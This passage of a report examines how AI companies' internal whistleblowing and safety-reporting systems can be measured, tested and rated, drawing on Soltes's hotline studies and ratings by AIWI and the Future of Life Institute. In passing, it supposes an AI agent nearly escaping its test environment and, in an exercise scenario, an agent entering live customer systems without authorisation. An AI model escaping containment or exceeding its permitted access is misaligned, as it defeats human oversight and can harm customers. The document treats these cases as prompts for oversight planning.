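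The study also provides little evidence about AI safety. Lawsuits are a fair measure of harassment or fraud, because the victims usually know what happened to them. But when an agent nearly escapes its test environment, nobody may have a reason to sue, however serious the near miss. And the reports came through a central software system, so the study cannot show whether local officers would have done better.

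Later work gives a reason not to aim only for more reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which the organisation punished misconduct only mildly and hesitantly, which the paper says is usual in real organisations. It concludes that a reporting system can backfire under those conditions. A laboratory experiment can isolate a cause in a way that company records cannot, but its participants have no careers or colleagues at stake. The lesson for an AI company is to record what happened after each report as well as how many reports were made.

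### The problem of small numbers

Most networks of local officers will handle too few serious cases for percentages to mean much. Suppose one in ten people who report suffers retaliation, and the network has 20 cases in a year. The chance that it sees no retaliation at all is

**0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12**

or 12%. About one such company in eight could therefore tell its board, truthfully, that nobody had suffered retaliation that year, although the underlying risk was 10%.

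| Cases | Chance of seeing none if 5% suffer retaliation | If 10% do | If 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 1% |
| 30 | 21% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% | Almost zero |

The calculation assumes that the company recognises every instance of retaliation. If it notices only half of them, a true rate of 10% looks like 5%, and the chance of seeing none in 20 cases rises to 36%. The calculation also assumes that each reporter's risk is independent. But one vindictive manager may punish three people in the same team while no retaliation happens in any other team.

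Other measures vary just as much from year to year. A company of 5,000 people might receive 15 safety reports a year. If investigators would substantiate 46% of such reports in the long run, they will usually substantiate between four and ten in a single year, or 27% to 67%. A manager who saw the share rise from 27% to 67% would probably credit the investigators, but chance alone could explain the rise.

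The company should show its board the counts next to the percentages and combine three years of data before it looks for a trend. It should never rank officers by their figures, because an officer with two cases a year can go from 0% substantiated to 100% by chance. With so few cases, directors can learn more from reading the cases than from the statistics. AI companies could also give their figures to a neutral body that publishes combined totals, but a company with a bad record has a reason not to take part.

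### Soltes's test of company hotlines

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested hotlines by using them. For *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), he sent four inquiries about possible misconduct to each of nearly 250 companies. According to the earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), he drew a random sample of 250 from 685 large and medium-sized listed American companies and sent the inquiries in random order over two months, through web forms and email. Two concerned bribery and financial manipulation, and two concerned harassment and discrimination. He checked for a reply after about two weeks.

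About a fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting. Soltes found disconnected phone lines, emails that bounced and links that led to the wrong page. One company's supposedly anonymous hotline accepted only emails from identifiable company accounts. At another, the employee who answered the phone told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offered to let him report anonymously. The true share of companies with obstacles may be higher, because 19 companies kept their hotline details where he could not test them.

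Once an inquiry got through, companies did much better. Only about 10% failed to respond in time, so Soltes rejected the view that most hotlines are just for show.

The replies were less consistent. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school, and the council might later decide on the company's zoning requests. Most companies asked for more information, but 46 gave a definite answer straight away. About half of those 46 said yes and the rest said no.

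Soltes's study is strong evidence about whether hotlines work, because failures such as a disconnected phone line can be observed directly. It is much weaker evidence about why some companies do better. For example, replies signed by a named person were more likely to treat the financial inquiry as serious (18%, compared with 4% of unsigned replies). Signing may make people more careful, or companies may assign a named person to questions that already worry them.

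He also ended each exchange after the company's first response, so a company could pass his test and still investigate badly. His sample left out small companies, which may have worse hotlines. The inquiries went to central channels, and this method is much harder to use on a local officer who hears concerns in casual conversation.

### How to test a network of local officers

**Trial reports.** Anthropic's policy provides for periodic tests of its hotline, and any company can copy the simplest part of Soltes's method. Twice a year, someone from outside the central office should try every published number, link and address from each site, outside office hours and on a personal phone. The tester should then send a trial report and check whether it reaches the case register, whether an acknowledgement arrives within two working days, and whether the company can ask an anonymous reporter a question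 without learning who they are.

Harvard's lawyers worried that Soltes's inquiries might amount to fraudulent misrepresentation, so he worded them as questions about what might happen, gave companies too little detail to start a costly investigation, and agreed not to name them. A company that tests its own staff with false reports faces less legal risk, but it could harm a real employee by inventing an accusation against them. Trial reports should therefore involve an invented person and project, and a lawyer for the board committee should know about each test and stop it before anyone is interviewed or a model is paused.

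Secret tests suit hotlines better than local officers. An officer who spends an hour comforting a colleague and then learns that the distress was an act may doubt the next person who cries. The company can instead test officers openly, with an actor playing the engineer and an experienced adviser watching. The adviser can check whether the officer explained the limits of confidentiality before hearing any details, and whether they asked about conflicts of interest. Giving all ten officers the same scenario would also reveal the kind of disagreement that Soltes found over the car park.

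**Exercises.** An exercise tests what happens after a staff member first talks to a local officer. For example, the central office could announce that an imaginary AI agent has entered live customer systems while the accountable executive is on a plane. Participants would then have to find the executive's substitute, reach the chair of the board committee and decide who can pause the agent. The organisers should time each step and include at least one person who refuses to act, to test whether the network still works when someone doesn't cooperate.

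An outside reviewer can audit closed cases to check whether the evidence supported each finding, whether anyone with a conflict of interest took part, and whether the company made the repairs it promised. A company of 5,000 employees might receive 83 reports in a year. At two hours each, reviewing all of them would take 166 hours, or just over four weeks of full-time work. That is practical, and it prevents the company from choosing which cases the reviewer sees.

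But an audit of closed cases cannot find reports that nobody recorded. To find those, the reviewer has to work backwards from things that went wrong. They could take the ten worst incidents of the past year, ask who had noticed a warning sign, and search the register for it. Soltes quotes a fraud investigator at the security company ADT who found that staff had called the hotline at least seven times over two years about one theft scheme. The scheme cost the company more than $100,000, and he thought the loss might have been only $7,000 if someone had investigated the first call properly. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face breach uncovered missed warnings in the same way.

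Anonymous surveys can reach people who never report anything. The most useful questions are whether respondents know who their local officer is, whether they saw a safety problem in the past year, whether they told anyone, and if not, why. The answers can also show that staff are reporting a smaller share of problems even as the number of reports rises. For example, if reports double from 40 to 80 in a year, but the survey suggests that staff noticed 100 problems in the first year and 400 in the second, the share they reported fell from 40% to 20%.

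In interviews with current and former insiders at AI companies, AIWI found that many did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned when an employee took training on whistleblowing. These accounts are reason to ask whether reporting systems work, but they don't show how common the problems are, because they come from people who chose to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers. A company can easily check whether managers are told who took the training by looking at who receives its training records.

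The Future of Life Institute suggests as good practice that at least 70% of staff should agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". A company should also check where the staff who disagree work, because the overall result is not very reassuring if they are all on the teams that train models. To keep people on small teams from being identified, an outside firm should run the survey and withhold results for any group with fewer than about ten answers, even though this means that a team of eight never gets its own figure.

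**Outside review.** Someone who does not depend on the central office should repeat the whole exercise every two or three years and report to the board committee. The reviewer needs access to the raw case files and the right to choose whom to interview, including reporters who have left. A company could ask its embedded evaluators to do part of this work, but they were hired for their knowledge of AI systems, and judging whether an interview was fair takes different experience.

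### How outsiders rate AI companies

Outside ratings of AI companies have so far examined mostly what companies write and say about their reporting systems. AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page one. AIWI found that the new policy addressed eight of the recommendations significantly or in part, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so the review may not have caused the changes.

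AIWI also found nothing in OpenAI's policy about performance indicators, monitoring the system or regularly reporting on how staff use it. OpenAI did not explicitly commit to some duties under SB 53, such as monthly updates throughout an investigation and quarterly reports to directors. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might do these things without mentioning them in the policy, and it called its assessment preliminary.

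The Future of Life Institute covers more companies in its July 2026 index. It scored their whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, grouped under five headings, and gave a zero wherever it had no information. An expert panel separately graded the companies' safety frameworks and their governance from A to F.

| Company | Whistleblowing policy quality (out of 10) | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
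|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | B- | B |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | C | C- |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 4.7 | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 0.5 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | F | F |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | D- | F |

The top three policy scores are nearly equal, but the companies' scores on individual items differ widely. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, and Anthropic got none. Anthropic got full marks on all four items specific to AI safety, while OpenAI scored zero on protecting people who take AI risks to outside safety bodies. Google scored slightly higher than OpenAI without publishing a policy, because the Institute also counted Google's survey answers.

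No company scored any points for measuring how well its system works, getting independent certification, or monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after a case closes. Some may do these things without disclosing them, but publishing such information is not unusual elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about their whistleblowing cases.

The grades for safety frameworks matter to local officers because staff who report misconduct often have to show that someone broke a framework. The Institute's reviewers found that companies rarely state their risk thresholds as numbers. An engineer can prove that a model scored above a fixed limit, but will struggle to prove that a risk was "significant" if the company decides what the word means.

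Raters can also disagree about the same company. The Institute gave OpenAI a score of zero for an anonymous system with secure two-way communication, but AIWI had listed two-way communication with anonymous reporters among the strengths of OpenAI's 2024 policy. The two ratings also aren't fully independent, because AIWI supported the Institute's research on whistleblowing policies and used data from the Institute's index in its review of OpenAI.

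A company can score well on its policies and still have a poor record. The Institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said the company had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. An emergency arbitration ruling barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

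The index came out before OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers. OpenAI may be rated lower for its reporting culture in the next edition, but its separate policy score could stay at 5.4 because that score is based on the company's documents and survey answers.
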